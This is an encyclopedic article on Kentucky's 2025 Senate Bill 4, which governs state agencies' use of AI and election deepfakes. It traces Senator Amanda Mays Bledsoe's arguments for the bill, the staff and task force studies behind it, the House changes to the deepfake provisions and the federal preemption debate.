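# Amanda Mays Bledsoe and Kentucky's 2025 law on government use of AI (Senate Bill 4)

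## How Kentucky came to consider rules for government use of AI

Senate Bill 4 (SB 4) is a 2025 Kentucky law on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in state government. It directs the Commonwealth Office of Technology (COT), which runs information technology for the executive branch, to set standards for how agencies use AI. It also creates an AI Governance Committee to write procedures for approving AI systems, and it lets candidates for office sue over undisclosed AI fakes in election messages. The Kentucky General Assembly's official record, *Senate Bill 4* (2025), lists Senators Amanda Mays Bledsoe and Brandon Storm as sponsors. Governor Andy Beshear signed the bill on 24 March 2025.

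Bledsoe, a Republican from Lexington, was the lead sponsor of SB 4. In the second half of 2024, she co-chaired the legislature's AI Task Force with Representative Josh Bray, a Republican from Mount Vernon. Meanwhile, legislative staff were finishing a separate study of AI in state agencies. Much of SB 4 responds to either the task force's work or the staff study. After the bill passed, Bledsoe and Bray led a second task force in 2025, which produced ten more recommendations, according to LexingtonKY.news' *AI task force advances recommendations for legislative session*.

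### How a bill becomes law in Kentucky

Kentucky's legislature, the General Assembly, has a 38-member Senate and a 100-member House of Representatives. According to the General Assembly's *Legislative Process*, a new bill goes first to a committee of the chamber where its sponsor introduced it. The committee can approve the bill, amend it, replace its text with a substitute, or kill it by doing nothing. A bill that leaves committee goes to the full chamber for debate and a vote. To pass, it needs a majority of the members voting, and that majority must include at least two-fifths of the chamber's members.

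The other chamber then follows much the same steps. If it changes the bill, the first chamber must agree to the changes ("concur"). If the first chamber refuses, a conference committee of senators and representatives can look for a compromise. The governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned. A majority of the members of each chamber can override a veto.

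The Senate passed its version of SB 4 on 28 February 2025. A House committee then rewrote the bill, and both chambers passed the rewritten text, the House substitute, on 13 March.

Most Kentucky laws take effect ninety days after the session ends. The state constitution makes an exception for emergency acts, which can become law as soon as the governor approves them (FindLaw, *Kentucky Constitution § 55. When laws to take effect; emergency legislation*). A majority of all elected members in each chamber (20 senators and 51 representatives) must vote for such an act, and each chamber's journal must state the reasons for the emergency. SB 4 declares an emergency in its title, so it took effect in March rather than late June.

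### What legislative staff found in the agencies

On 6 March 2024 the Legislative Oversight and Investigations Committee, a joint committee that reviews how state government works, told its staff to examine the executive branch's use of AI. Storm, later Bledsoe's co-sponsor, co-chaired the committee. On 10 October 2024 the committee adopted the resulting report, the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Executive Branch Use Of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (Research Report 491).

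Staff surveyed the technology heads of nine cabinets, the large departments of the executive branch. They also interviewed officials at COT and several other agencies, and received survey answers from chief information officers in 13 other states. They compared Kentucky's rules with federal guidance, chiefly the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They worked with COT on an inventory of AI systems, asking each cabinet which systems it used, what it used them for, who had developed them, and whether the agency could audit them.

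Seven cabinets reported 38 systems between them.

| Cabinet | Systems reported | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public Protection | 14 | Speech-to-text transcription; analysis of health care provider networks |
| Transportation | 11 | Image recognition; analysis of large datasets |
| Health and Family Services | 5 | Chatbot for the Kynect benefits service; data extraction from forms |
| Education and Labor | 4 | Phone and chat service for unemployment claimants |
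| Energy and Environment | 2 | Canva (graphic design); Grammarly (writing suggestions) |
| Personnel | 1 | Course recommendations for state employees |
| Tourism, Arts, and Heritage | 1 | Organizing images and documents |
| Finance and Administration | 0 | |
| Justice | 0 | |

Most of this is office software. AI came closest to dealing directly with the public in customer service. *Executive Branch Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2024), a set of staff slides for the Kentucky Legislative Oversight and Investigations Committee, describes one case in the unemployment insurance office, where an Amazon product takes calls and chat messages from claimants, gives them curated answers, and transcribes and analyzes their conversations with the office's agents. Eight of the nine cabinets told the committee's staff that AI had a minor effect on their operations, and the Justice Cabinet reported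 no effect.

Staff acknowledged that the count was rough. No law required the cabinets to answer, so a zero might mean that a cabinet had no AI or that it did not reply. Staff counted only licensed products whose main function is AI. This left out ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, which agencies also reported using, and older programs with new AI features. The inventory does show that the state had no better list. Cabinets could audit only half of the systems in the inventory.

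Part of the trouble was that nobody had settled what counted as AI. The Energy and Environment Cabinet told staff in one survey that it was not using AI, but the inventory lists two systems there. Only the Cabinet for Health and Family Services had a formal definition, and five of the other eight cabinets had no process for overseeing AI. Bray counted defining AI among the task force's hardest jobs, because spell check and predictive text had existed for years before programs that generate images and video (McGary, 2024, *Kentucky legislature AI Task Force co-chair discusses artificial intelligence's evolving challenges*).

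It was easier to identify gaps in policy than to measure how much the state used AI. Kentucky had no statewide rules for overseeing AI and no official inventory. COT had to approve nearly all technology purchases, but it had no purchasing policy specific to AI and no method for assessing AI risks. The AI category in its catalog of approved technology was empty. Other states were moving faster. Staff counted 68 pieces of AI legislation that 31 states had passed in 2024, according to a follow-up for Senator Reginald Thomas, the Kentucky Legislative Oversight and Investigations Committee's *Legislative Oversight And Investigations Committee Meeting Request* (2024).

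The health cabinet was the exception. Its policy requires an internal AI Governance Committee to approve every AI system, including AI features that a vendor adds to an existing product. Staff must test tools for bias before deployment and keep a human involved in oversight. Vendors must be open about their models, and employees on AI projects must take training every year. Kentucky Legislative Research Commission staff judged the policy consistent with federal guidance and recommended it as a model for the whole state. But even this cabinet had no working list of its AI systems, though its policy called for an inventory of AI projects. SB 4 later gave the statewide committee the same name as the cabinet's committee.

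Staff drew 11 major conclusions, made seven recommendations to COT and put five "matters for legislative consideration" to the General Assembly. They asked COT to define AI, regulate how agencies buy and use it, train employees, devise a risk assessment and publish an inventory every year. Their suggestions to the legislature included adding definitions of AI to Kentucky Revised Statutes (KRS) 42.722 and a duty for COT to regulate AI to KRS 42.726.

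### COT's response

COT had already seen the recommendations in draft. Stevens had sent them in September to Ruth Day, the state's chief information officer, on a response form (Stevens, 2024, *Agency Response to Confidential Draft Recommendations*). COT partly agreed with six of the seven recommendations and fully agreed with the other, a review of whether an inventory of all state technology would be worth the effort.

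COT objected mainly to the proposed form of the rules. Staff wanted administrative regulations, the formal rules that agencies issue under state law. COT answered that existing law already gave it broad authority over state technology, and that it exercised this authority through policies on its website because they affected nobody outside state government. It also warned that AI was changing too fast for a definition in statute to stay relevant. This argument has some merit, because an agency can revise an internal policy quickly, but it could also weaken the policy without the legislature having any say.

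For the inventory, COT preferred to buy software that would track AI uses in real time, and it cautioned that some uses should be left off any list for security reasons. It declined to advise the General Assembly on the five legislative matters, but it marked "disagree" on the one that would add the duty to regulate AI to KRS 42.726.

SB 4 adds definitions to KRS 42.722 and, in KRS 42.726, requires the Commonwealth Office of Technology (COT) to set policy standards for AI. COT has since issued its *CIO 126 Artificial Intelligence Policy*, which repeats the statute's definition of a high-risk system.

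### The 2024 AI Task Force

The task force began with a resolution that Bray introduced in January 2024. The House adopted it 93–0, but the official record, the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Concurrent Resolution 38* (2024), ends with its referral to a Senate committee. Research Report 491 states that the General Assembly passed legislation to create the group, which does not fit that record. More likely, the Legislative Research Commission, the panel of legislative leaders that runs the assembly between sessions, created the task force under its own authority to set up special study committees. Senate President Robert Stivers named Bledsoe to the task force in June, according to The Advocate-Messenger's *Senator Bledsoe appointed to Artificial Intelligence task force* (2024).

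According to the Kentucky Artificial Intelligence Task Force's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting of the 2024 Interim* (2024), the task force was to study how Kentucky agencies, other states, businesses and the federal government were using AI. It would then recommend how AI could benefit state agencies and what legislation was needed to protect consumers. This was broader than the staff study, which covered only the executive branch. Storm and Thomas sat on both the task force and the oversight committee, as did Representatives John Blanton and Pamela Stevenson.

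The group met six times between July and November. Microsoft and the national association of state chief information officers testified at the first meeting, and Google and COT testified in August. The September witnesses included the University of Kentucky, the insurer Elevance Health and the health cabinet. In October, members heard from the Transportation Cabinet, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and Secretary of State Michael Adams, who oversees elections. Witnesses from the Attorney General's office, Amazon and the state Board of Social Work testified at the end of that month.

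Some of the testimony covered ways governments were already using AI. The Kentucky Artificial Intelligence Task Force's *Minutes of the 2nd Meeting of the 2024 Interim* (2024) record that in August, Representative Suzanne Miles asked about Illinois, where by her figures AI had cut unemployment calls from 800,000 to 40,000. Chris Hein of Google, which sells such systems to governments, replied that the main result was higher customer satisfaction. He also described spotting fraud in several states by looking for patterns in the data. The task force's *Minutes of the Fifth Meeting of the 2024 Interim* (2024) record that in October, Wil Schroder of the Attorney General's office described police departments using AI to go through hundreds of hours of body-camera footage.

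Day told members that Kentucky agencies, by contrast, were making limited use of AI. The Levisa Lazer's *Task force receives update on state use of AI* (2024) reported that COT had been studying the technology for almost a year. COT had concluded that a person must review everything produced by generative AI (systems that create text, images or other content), and it had added a caution about such tools to annual employee training. No policy yet barred employees from using AI products that the state had not bought. Day expected to publish COT's AI policies in late November.

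On 13 November the task force adopted seven findings and 11 recommendations, listed in the Kentucky House Majority Caucus' *Artificial Intelligence Task Force shares findings and recommendations for responsible implementation* (2024). The findings are very general: AI is advancing, government and business use it, other states are investing in it, it has proved useful in health care, and people worry about the lack of safety legislation. The recommendations are more specific, and three matter most for SB 4.

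Recommendation 1 was to consider legislation setting policy standards for the state's use of AI, covering ethics, approval, disclosure, risks from outside vendors, and citizens' data privacy. This became the larger part of SB 4. Recommendation 4, to consider legislation to protect election integrity, became the part on election messages. Bledsoe and Thomas had already proposed a bill on election deepfakes, SB 131, which died in the House in 2024, as Hoptown Chronicle's *Kentucky lawmakers wrap up their first examination of artificial intelligence* noted.

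Recommendation 2 urged the federal government to regulate AI immediately. After SB 4 passed, Bledsoe again called on Congress to set a framework for the private sector in the Kentucky Senate Republicans' *Bledsoe's bill establishing AI framework for state government and promoting innovation*.

Recommendation 3 was for legislative staff to provide a definition of AI, and SB 4 contains several definitions. The other seven recommendations were outside the bill's main subjects and covered college credit for AI training, patient privacy, the use of a person's likeness, research funding, disclosure by chatbots, AI governance at infrastructure providers, and electricity supply. Bledsoe told the task force that it made sense to wait for the courts before legislating on the use of a person's likeness.

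### The terms SB 4 uses

The scope of the law's rules for government depends on two definitions. The Kentucky General Assembly defined a consequential decision as one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on the services, costs or terms that a citizen or business gets. Refusing someone a benefit would be an example. A high-risk AI system is one that makes such a decision by itself or is a substantial factor in making it. The act uses the term "deployer" for a state body that puts such a system into use, so the term doesn't cover a private company using AI on its own account.

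As enacted, Senate Bill 4 does not treat a system as high-risk if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, or does preparatory work for an assessment. It also excludes systems that look for patterns in past decisions, provided they are not meant to replace or influence human judgment without human review. Grammarly would therefore not be high-risk, but a program that ruled on unemployment claims by itself would be. Software like the health cabinet's ABBYY Vantage, which turns scanned forms and faxes into data, is harder to classify. Its work is probably preparatory, although a misread form could still affect what happens to a claim.

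The election part of Senate Bill 4 defines synthetic media as a realistic but false recording of a real person, commonly called a deepfake. It defines an electioneering communication as a message that names a candidate or ballot measure and reaches voters within 45 days before an election, with some exceptions.

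## Bledsoe's reasons for the bill

Bledsoe made five main arguments for SB 4. She said that AI was advancing quickly, so the state needed guidelines now, and that people had to stay accountable for decisions that involved AI. She argued that disclosure and oversight would preserve public trust, and that rules were compatible with innovation and efficiency. She also said the state should govern its own use of AI and leave private companies to Congress.

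Bledsoe makes this case most fully in a press release of 18 February 2025, the day she and Bray announced the legislation. It is online under the title *Bledsoe Introduces the Right of Publicity Act* (Kentucky Senate Republicans, 2025). The title refers to another of her bills, Senate Bill 7 (SB 7), but the text is about SB 4.

Ten days later, Bledsoe repeated much of the release on the Senate floor, often nearly word for word. In the release, AI was "a powerful tool, but it should never become a crutch". In the speech, it was "certainly a powerful tool", with the rest of the sentence unchanged, according to Louisville Public Media's *Kentucky Senate passes bill that would regulate the state government's use* (2025). She also used lines from the release that it had not attributed to her, such as a promise of safeguards "to ensure AI does not undermine election integrity".

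The release ends with a note that the caucus developed it "with AI assistance, guided by prompt engineering and human policy review". The same note appears on the caucus's 28 February release, Kentucky Senate Republicans' *Senate Passes Bledsoe's Bill Establishing an AI Framework for State Government* (2025), but not on its 13 March statement. The note does not identify which sentences the AI helped with, so some of the phrasing may not have started with Bledsoe. She adopted the words by speaking them in the Senate, but her later interviews are better evidence of how she made the case without a script.

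### AI is moving too fast to wait

"We need to establish clear guidelines now to protect Kentuckians into the future," Bledsoe said in a Kentucky Senate Republicans release on 18 February, adding that keeping up with the technology would already be a challenge. She compared AI to personal computing, the internet and mobile technology, each of which had built on the last and sped up how people live and work. In the group's 13 March statement on the bill's final passage, she called it "a critical first step" and said that legislators must keep adapting their policies.

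AI's rapid development is also a reason to wait, because a rule that suits today's systems may not suit next year's. COT had raised this objection to putting a definition of AI in statute. Bledsoe's answer was to pass an initial framework and revise it later. This makes sense if the General Assembly, which meets for only part of each year, keeps revisiting the law. Her case was also preventive, and in these statements she gave no example of a state agency's AI system harming a Kentuckian.

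In November 2024, when the task force discussed the use of a person's likeness, Bledsoe preferred waiting for court decisions over "trying to legislate in the front end", Hoptown Chronicle reported. But on 5 March 2025, the Senate passed her bill on that subject, SB 7. "Technology moves faster than the law," she said in Kentucky Senate Republicans' *Bledsoe's Right of Publicity Act Passes Senate* (2025), adding that AI could now fabricate false images "with terrifying accuracy".

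The two positions are closer than they look, because SB 7 was narrow. It would have let people sue when images of their unclothed body were used commercially without their consent, including images that a computer had created or altered to look like them. The bill exempted legitimate journalism, art and entertainment, and it put no liability on internet providers, general search engines or cloud services. Her November remark was about likeness in general, and she said the task force had chosen that term because it was broad.

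Even so, SB 7 was introduced without waiting for the courts, as was the bill on election deepfakes that she and Thomas introduced in 2024. Bledsoe seems to have been willing to act early against a specific abuse with an obvious victim, but more cautious about wider questions of who owns a face or a voice, though she did not draw this distinction herself. By late 2025 she had returned to the wider question, leading a task force discussion of possible legislation on property rights in a person's image, according to the Kentucky General Assembly (2025).

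### People must stay accountable

Bledsoe said on 18 February that SB 4 would ensure the state used AI "transparently, responsibly, and with human accountability at every level". She said AI could improve human efficiency and decision-making but must not replace it.

Her warnings about replacement and about a "crutch" are about different dangers. A program replaces human judgment when it refuses someone a benefit and nobody reviews the refusal. It becomes a crutch when an official reviews the case but approves whatever the program recommends. Requiring an official's signature addresses the first danger but may do little about the second, since the official can be formally accountable without exercising much judgment. Bledsoe did not explain how agencies would guard against this.

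"At every level" also sounds broader than the approach Bledsoe described later. In April 2025 she told the University of Kentucky's trustees that the state should take more risk with AI where it made the most sense, as in constituent services and streamlining government, and pull back where AI "might be more than we want government to have". Her remarks appear in *Legislators Discuss Future of A.I. Task Force*, a clip from KET, Kentucky's public television network.

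In a February 2026 interview on the University of Kentucky podcast *Behind the Blue*, Bledsoe said the goal was to set guardrails for higher-risk tools that help make decisions, not to regulate every minor use of technology. "AI is not spellcheck," she said, stressing that government systems need closer scrutiny when they generate new outputs or influence decisions.

The distinction is less clear than that, since Grammarly was on the state's own inventory of AI systems and Bray had named spell check as one of the things that made AI hard to define. But the practical point is sound. A mistaken comma does much less harm than a mistaken refusal of unemployment benefits, and suggested commas don't each need a formal review. By this reasoning, the office software that made up most of the inventory would need little scrutiny.

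### Disclosure, oversight and public trust

When the Senate passed the bill on 28 February, Bledsoe said it would "maintain trust in government operations and our electoral process", according to Kentucky Senate Republicans. The caucus's description of the bill ten days earlier shows what she meant about government operations. Agencies would have to disclose their use of AI, assess its risks, get COT's approval before putting a system into service, and report regularly to COT on the systems they used. A new committee would write standards at least as strict as those of NIST or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

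Bledsoe cited no survey or study showing that such measures increase trust in government. They could reduce it if people learn about uses of AI that they dislike. That possibility doesn't justify hiding those uses, but it suggests that transparency is easier to defend as a duty the state owes its citizens than as a way to win their trust. Bledsoe came close to describing it as a duty in KET's *2025 Kentucky General Assembly Session in Review* (2025) on 31 March, when she spoke of transparency together with protecting citizens and their rights.

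On the same program she gave another reason for wanting oversight that had not been in the press releases. She said legislators had approached the governor's office about AI and met with "disinterest", and that the office had not reported back in November on its plans. She was probably referring to COT's AI policies, which Day had expected to publish late that month. If so, the bill's reporting rules would also give legislators information they had failed to get by asking.

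This was one side of a partisan argument. Bledsoe belongs to the Republican majority, and Beshear is a Democrat. Senator Gerald Neal, the Senate's Democratic leader, said on the program that the legislature had tried to undermine the governor's authority. Bledsoe also said that Beshear had signed SB 4 but commented that he would not implement it, because it came without funding. But by late June, COT officials told the task force that their policies were almost finished and that the governance committee existed, according to Kentucky Senate Republicans' *Bledsoe Leads Kentucky AI Task Force Into Second Phase* (2025).

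### Innovation and efficiency

Bledsoe presented SB 4 as a way to encourage AI in government as well as to control it. The main provision behind this claim required each cabinet to report by 1 December on AI uses that might benefit its agencies. Under the February plan, COT would compile these reports for the General Assembly, which could use them to shape later policy.

The reporting requirement is modest. It may prompt a cabinet to look for useful tools it would otherwise have missed, but it does not commit the cabinet to trying any of them. The risk assessments and approvals would also add steps before an agency could use a new system. Whether the bill sped up or slowed down the use of helpful AI would depend largely on how long those steps took, and Bledsoe gave no estimate.

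Bledsoe also gave no figures for the benefits in the releases or the reported parts of her floor speech, though the task force had heard some, including Miles's numbers on unemployment calls in Illinois. On KET in March, she said SB 4 had "great things" for cabinets to do to make government more efficient and serve constituents better, but she didn't name a project or a saving.

Her better argument, which she made to the university trustees in April, was that rules based on risk let the state move quickly on some uses and carefully on others. This is plausible, since an agency may be readier to try a chatbot if it knows which rules apply. But it was a prediction, and in the spring of 2025 the law was too new to provide any evidence.

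"I want to be optimistic about the future of this technology," Bledsoe said after the task force met in June, according to Kentucky Senate Republicans. She mentioned government efficiency, responsiveness to constituents and the nation's progress in the private sector. She also called people's concern about AI's effect on the workforce "completely understandable" and said she wanted policy that "protects people while embracing innovation".

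### The state's role and Congress's role

On 28 February 2025, Bledsoe called on Congress to set a framework for the private sector that would promote efficiency and innovation, "but most importantly safety of American citizens and their privacy". She repeated the call on 13 March. In April she told the trustees that the task force had decided "to really stay only on the public sector".

That was not quite true of her bills, because the election part of SB 4 applied to messages from private campaigns and SB 7 was aimed at people who made commercial use of someone's image. But both dealt with particular abuses, and neither set general rules for companies that build or sell AI.

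The bill's restraint suited businesses. Kate Shanks of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce testified to the task force on 26 June 2025 that conflicting state laws on AI could become as costly as those on data privacy. She cited research that put the cost of inconsistent privacy policies at up to $112 billion a year for American businesses. That figure helps explain why businesses were worried, but it is an upper estimate for privacy laws and doesn't measure what AI laws would cost. WUKY (2025), a public radio station in Lexington, reported that the Chamber wanted a federal framework. The Chamber recommended that states take a flexible, incremental approach. SB 4 mostly avoided the problem of conflicting laws because it governed state agencies, although companies selling AI to those agencies would still have to meet Kentucky's standards.

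Congress was then considering a much blunter answer to the patchwork of state AI laws. The House version of President Trump's tax and budget bill would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, according to WUKY's *Kentucky is among the states stepping into AI regulation*. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, was one of the ban's main defenders. In KET's *KY Congressman Discusses Ban on States Enforcing A.I. Policy*, he argued that the Constitution's Commerce Clause gave Congress authority over AI, and that even the federal government would struggle to deal with 50 different systems. The aim was a national standard. Guthrie conceded that it would have been best to present one with the ban, but said "we're still working on the guardrail".

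In an interview that aired on 9 June in KET's *Poverty Keeping KY Kids From Rebounding in School* (2025), Bledsoe said that ten years was an "eternity" in AI and amounted to telling states not to act at all. But she had some sympathy with the other side, because the federal government planned to spend $500 million on AI tools and did not want states complicating the work. She said technology companies had turned to Washington because some states had gone much further than Kentucky, which had been "thoughtful" enough to put guardrails only on its own government.

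She then said both that she preferred to keep the matter local and that she didn't know "how we could have 50 approaches" to AI. These statements are easier to reconcile if they are about different rules, and she wanted states to control their own agencies and Congress to set one standard for companies. She also said Congress had already had a chance to regulate AI. StateScoop reported that more than 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, signed a letter opposing the ban, and her objection was less sweeping than theirs.

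It was unclear whether the ban would have affected SB 4. In KET's *Kentucky's A.I. Task Force Reconvenes in Frankfort* (2025), Shanks told members that the original House text covered state limits on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. Shanks thought that "tech neutral" laws might be exempt, such as a child protection law that treats computer-generated images like any others. SB 4 is specifically about AI, so it would have been hard to defend on that ground. Jim Barnhart, COT's chief information officer, told WUKY that it was "premature" to judge the effects.

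By 1 July 2025, the proposed ban had been shortened to five years, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). That day the U.S. Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the federal bill, a result the Center for American Progress (2025) attributed to drafting flaws and procedural problems. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, called the vote a clear rejection of the moratorium but argued that the pressure to centralize authority would persist.

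On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI rules, arguing that a patchwork of them could stifle the industry (WUKY's *Trump bars state action on AI* (2025)). In June, Bledsoe had been concerned about consistency and did not describe state rules as stifling innovation. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, so SB 4 remained law.

In June 2026 two members of Congress released a draft Great American AI Act, which would override some state AI laws for three years. A group of 203 state legislators wrote to oppose it, according to the Office of Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). They objected to a provision on laws about developing AI models. SB 4 would probably fall outside that provision because it governs how agencies use AI.

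By early December 2026, Congress had not passed the framework that Bledsoe asked for, but it had acted on a narrower problem that also concerned her. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent, and set a 48-hour deadline for taking them down.

### How her emphasis changed

In May 2025, after SB 4 had become law, Bledsoe told WUKY (2025) that the second task force would look at "the uses of AI", including how much data and energy it required. She had already told the university trustees that Kentucky's cheap energy gave it an advantage in attracting data centers. But she noted that data centers use a lot of power and bring few jobs, which left the state with difficult decisions.

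By November the agenda dealt more with private companies. The task force's ten recommendations included protecting consumers from data collection, according to KET, and lawmakers were also to consider more protection for minors on social media. Bledsoe said the recommendations were "broadly worded, so that we can use them as legislation moving forward", WUKY reported. Bray thought some were better suited to the federal level, according to Glasgow News 1.

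In the February 2026 podcast, Bledsoe again raised consumer protection, privacy and the safety of minors online. She still described SB 4 in terms of transparency and accountability, but now put more emphasis on limiting its rules to higher-risk tools. The newer topics are harder to reconcile with leaving regulation of the private sector to Congress, since protecting consumers and children online usually means regulating companies. Bledsoe did not cite the year without a federal framework as her reason for the state to act, though it would have been a good one.

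## The bill's passage and the dispute over election deepfakes

Bledsoe filed SB 4 on 18 February 2025, and Beshear signed it just under five weeks later. The bill passed every floor vote by a wide margin. The main recorded objection was to Sections 4 and 5, which cover deepfakes in election messages, not to the rules on how agencies use AI. The House narrowed those two sections before final passage.

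### The Senate vote

On the day Bledsoe filed SB 4, Bray filed a companion bill, House Bill 672 (HB 672), which Kentucky Senate Republicans described as "mirror legislation". Companion bills let both chambers start on a proposal at once, though only one has to pass. SB 4 went forward, and the last date in the Kentucky General Assembly entry for HB 672 is 26 February, the day a Senate committee approved SB 4.

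The full Senate passed SB 4 on 28 February by 30 votes to 3, with five senators not voting. Republicans Steve Rawlings, Aaron Reed and Gex Williams voted against it (Kentucky General Assembly, 2025).

### Williams's objection

Williams filed an amendment on the day of the vote. It would have deleted Sections 4 and 5 and left the rules for state agencies alone (Kentucky General Assembly, 2025). It would also have removed the emergency clause's phrase about protecting candidates and election officers from "fraudulent misrepresentations". The Senate apparently never voted on the amendment. The bill's official history lists the filing but no vote, and the spaces for "Adopted" and "Rejected" on the amendment form are blank.

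Louisville Public Media (2025) reported that Williams called the two sections an infringement of free speech. He supported much of the rest of the bill and asked the House to fix the election part. Roll calls record votes but not the reasons for them, so Rawlings and Reed may have objected to something else.

The objection had some merit against the Senate version, which would have let a judge stop someone from publishing a political message in the weeks before an election. American courts rarely allow the government to block speech in advance, and they protect political speech more strongly than most other kinds. The argument for allowing it here is that damages awarded a year later can't undo a lost election. Bledsoe said of her earlier deepfake bill, SB 131, that it is "far easier to spread a lie sometimes than combat the truth" (WEKU, 2024).

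Williams had also criticized SB 131, but for covering too little, and had cast the only committee vote against it. The bill applied to candidates, their committees and political parties during the 30 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election. It left out independent groups, including "dark money" groups, which can keep their donors secret. Bledsoe acknowledged the gap, telling WUKY that the bill was "pretty tailored to mimic what campaign law we already have" and would not stop people acting "on the side".

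The Senate amended SB 131 and passed it on 23 February 2024. This time Williams voted yes, according to BillSponsor's *Kentucky Senate Bill 131* (2024). The bill went to the House elections committee on 7 March and got no further, as LegiScan's *KY SB131* (2024) shows.

His two complaints are in tension, since a law that also covered independent groups would restrict more speech. They are easier to reconcile if he thought no rule was better than one that burdened candidates, who already have to identify themselves in their advertising, and left outside groups free to run the same fakes. But this is a guess, and his floor vote for SB 131 doesn't fit it well.

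### What the House changed

The House Small Business and Information Technology Committee received SB 4 on 7 March and approved a substitute on 12 March. Secretary of State Michael Adams testified there with Bledsoe about changes meant to address First Amendment concerns, according to Kentucky Senate Republicans. The substitute kept Sections 4 and 5 but made them much weaker, and it also revised the duties of state agencies.

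The table compares the Senate version (Kentucky General Assembly, 2025) with the final law, *AN ACT relating to protection of information and declaring an emergency* (Kentucky General Assembly).

| | Senate version | House substitute (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Candidates and election officers | Candidates |
| What a judge can order | A ban on publishing the fake | A clear disclosure |
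| Damages | Yes | Not under this law |
| Kinds of fake | Images, audio and video | Audio and video |
| How someone made it | "Generative adversarial network techniques or other digital technology" | "Generative adversarial network techniques" |
| How it reaches voters | Broadcast, internet, phone, print, mail or hand delivery | Broadcast, internet, phone or other electronic means |
| Special penalty for disobeying the judge | None | Felony penalty |

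The most important change is to what a judge can order. Under the enacted law, a candidate can ask the court to make the message's sponsor, meaning whoever ultimately paid for it, add a disclosure that viewers are likely to notice. The sponsor can keep running the fake with a label, but would have to withdraw it if they refuse to add one. A candidate could still pursue other remedies, such as suing for defamation.

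Under these provisions, the duty to label a deepfake begins only when a judge orders it, although a sponsor who adds a clear disclosure from the start has a complete defense. Neither version expressly exempts satire, but an obvious joke would probably not be covered, because the fake must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it shows the candidate.

The House also gave news organizations more protection. The Senate version already exempted newspaper articles and broadcasters' editorials, and the House substitute added genuine newscasts, interviews, documentaries and live coverage of news events, as long as the broadcaster does not remove or alter a disclaimer the sponsor provided. Without this change, a television report about a deepfake might have counted as an electioneering communication.

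Adams got less than he had wanted. In October 2024 he asked the task force to consider "prohibiting impersonation of election officials", according to the Northern Kentucky Tribune's *KY Secretary of State urges state lawmakers to protect election officials*. He compared it to impersonating a peace officer, which is already illegal. He also mentioned a political consultant whom the Federal Communications Commission had fined $6 million over fake robocalls to New Hampshire voters.

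The Senate version let election officers sue, but the House removed that right. In the emergency clause, lawmakers still describe it as critically important to protect "candidates and election officers". Removing the right mattered less than it might seem, because even the Senate version covered only messages that named a candidate or ballot measure. It usually would not have covered a deepfake of a county clerk announcing the wrong election date.

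The House made the law tougher in one respect. A sponsor who ignores an order to add a disclosure faces the penalty for breaking the state's "paid for by" rule, which requires political advertising to identify who paid for it under the Kentucky General Assembly's *Identification of contributors and advertisers*. A knowing violation is a Class D felony, the lowest class of felony in Kentucky, under the General Assembly's *Penalties*. SB 4 does not make it a crime to publish an unlabeled deepfake of a candidate, but leaving off the label after a judge has ordered it can be a crime.

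### Final passage and Beshear's signature

The House passed the substitute on the morning of 13 March by 86 votes to 10. The opponents were Democrat Ashley Tackett Laferty and nine Republicans: Josh Calloway, Jennifer Decker, Steven Doan, Kim Holloway, Savannah Maddox, Candy Massaroni, Marianne Proctor, Felicia Rabourn and TJ Roberts. WKU Public Radio's *AI ‘deepfake’ ads attack Massie and Gallrein in northern Kentucky GOP primary* (2026) described the bill's opponents as a few Republicans, largely from the party's "liberty wing". That fairly describes the group, apart from Tackett Laferty, but it doesn't explain why each of them voted no.

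That afternoon the Senate accepted the House's changes and passed the bill 33–4. Rawlings, Reed and Williams voted no again, joined by Shelley Funke Frommeyer, a Republican who had voted for the Senate version. The five senators who had missed the February vote, including Stivers, the Senate president, and Neal, the Democratic leader, all voted yes. Williams had asked the House to fix the election provisions. The House had removed the power to block publication, but this was evidently not enough to win his vote.

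Beshear signed SB 4 on 24 March, and it took effect immediately under its emergency clause. His office's announcement described the bill in two sentences, and he does not appear to have published a fuller explanation. Bledsoe said on KET that he had said he would not implement the law without funding. Her secondhand account concerns agencies' duties and does not show what he thought of the deepfake provisions.

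The signed act includes the election deepfake provisions in Sections 4 and 5, though some legislative trackers wrongly say that the House removed them. Byte Back AI's *Kentucky Enacts Far-Reaching Bill on State Use of AI* correctly reported that candidates could get an injunction against a deepfake's sponsor, but the injunction can only require a disclosure.

### How the law would apply to one fake video

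Suppose a candidate for the Kentucky House finds a realistic fake video of herself online 30 days before the primary. The video names her, shows her taking a bribe and has no label identifying it as fake. A rival candidate's campaign paid for it.

The video falls within the period the law covers, which is the 45 days before a primary or regular election. It also names a candidate for state office and reaches voters in her district electronically. But the law excludes any message that counts as a "contribution" or an "independent expenditure" under Kentucky's campaign finance law, as did the Senate version.

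The rival's video is neither a contribution nor an independent expenditure. Under the Kentucky General Assembly's *Definitions for chapter*, a contribution is mainly money, goods or services that someone gives to a candidate or committee, so a campaign that buys its own ad does not receive one. An independent expenditure must involve no coordination with any candidate or campaign committee, which rules out a campaign's own ad. The candidate can therefore go to court if the video meets the definition of synthetic media.

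Now suppose an independent group pays for the same video and has no contact with the rival's campaign. If the video ends with "Vote against her on Tuesday", it is an independent expenditure because it expressly calls for a candidate's defeat. The law does not apply, so she cannot use it to get a disclosure. If the group leaves out that line and just shows the fake bribe, the video is probably not an independent expenditure, and the law does apply.

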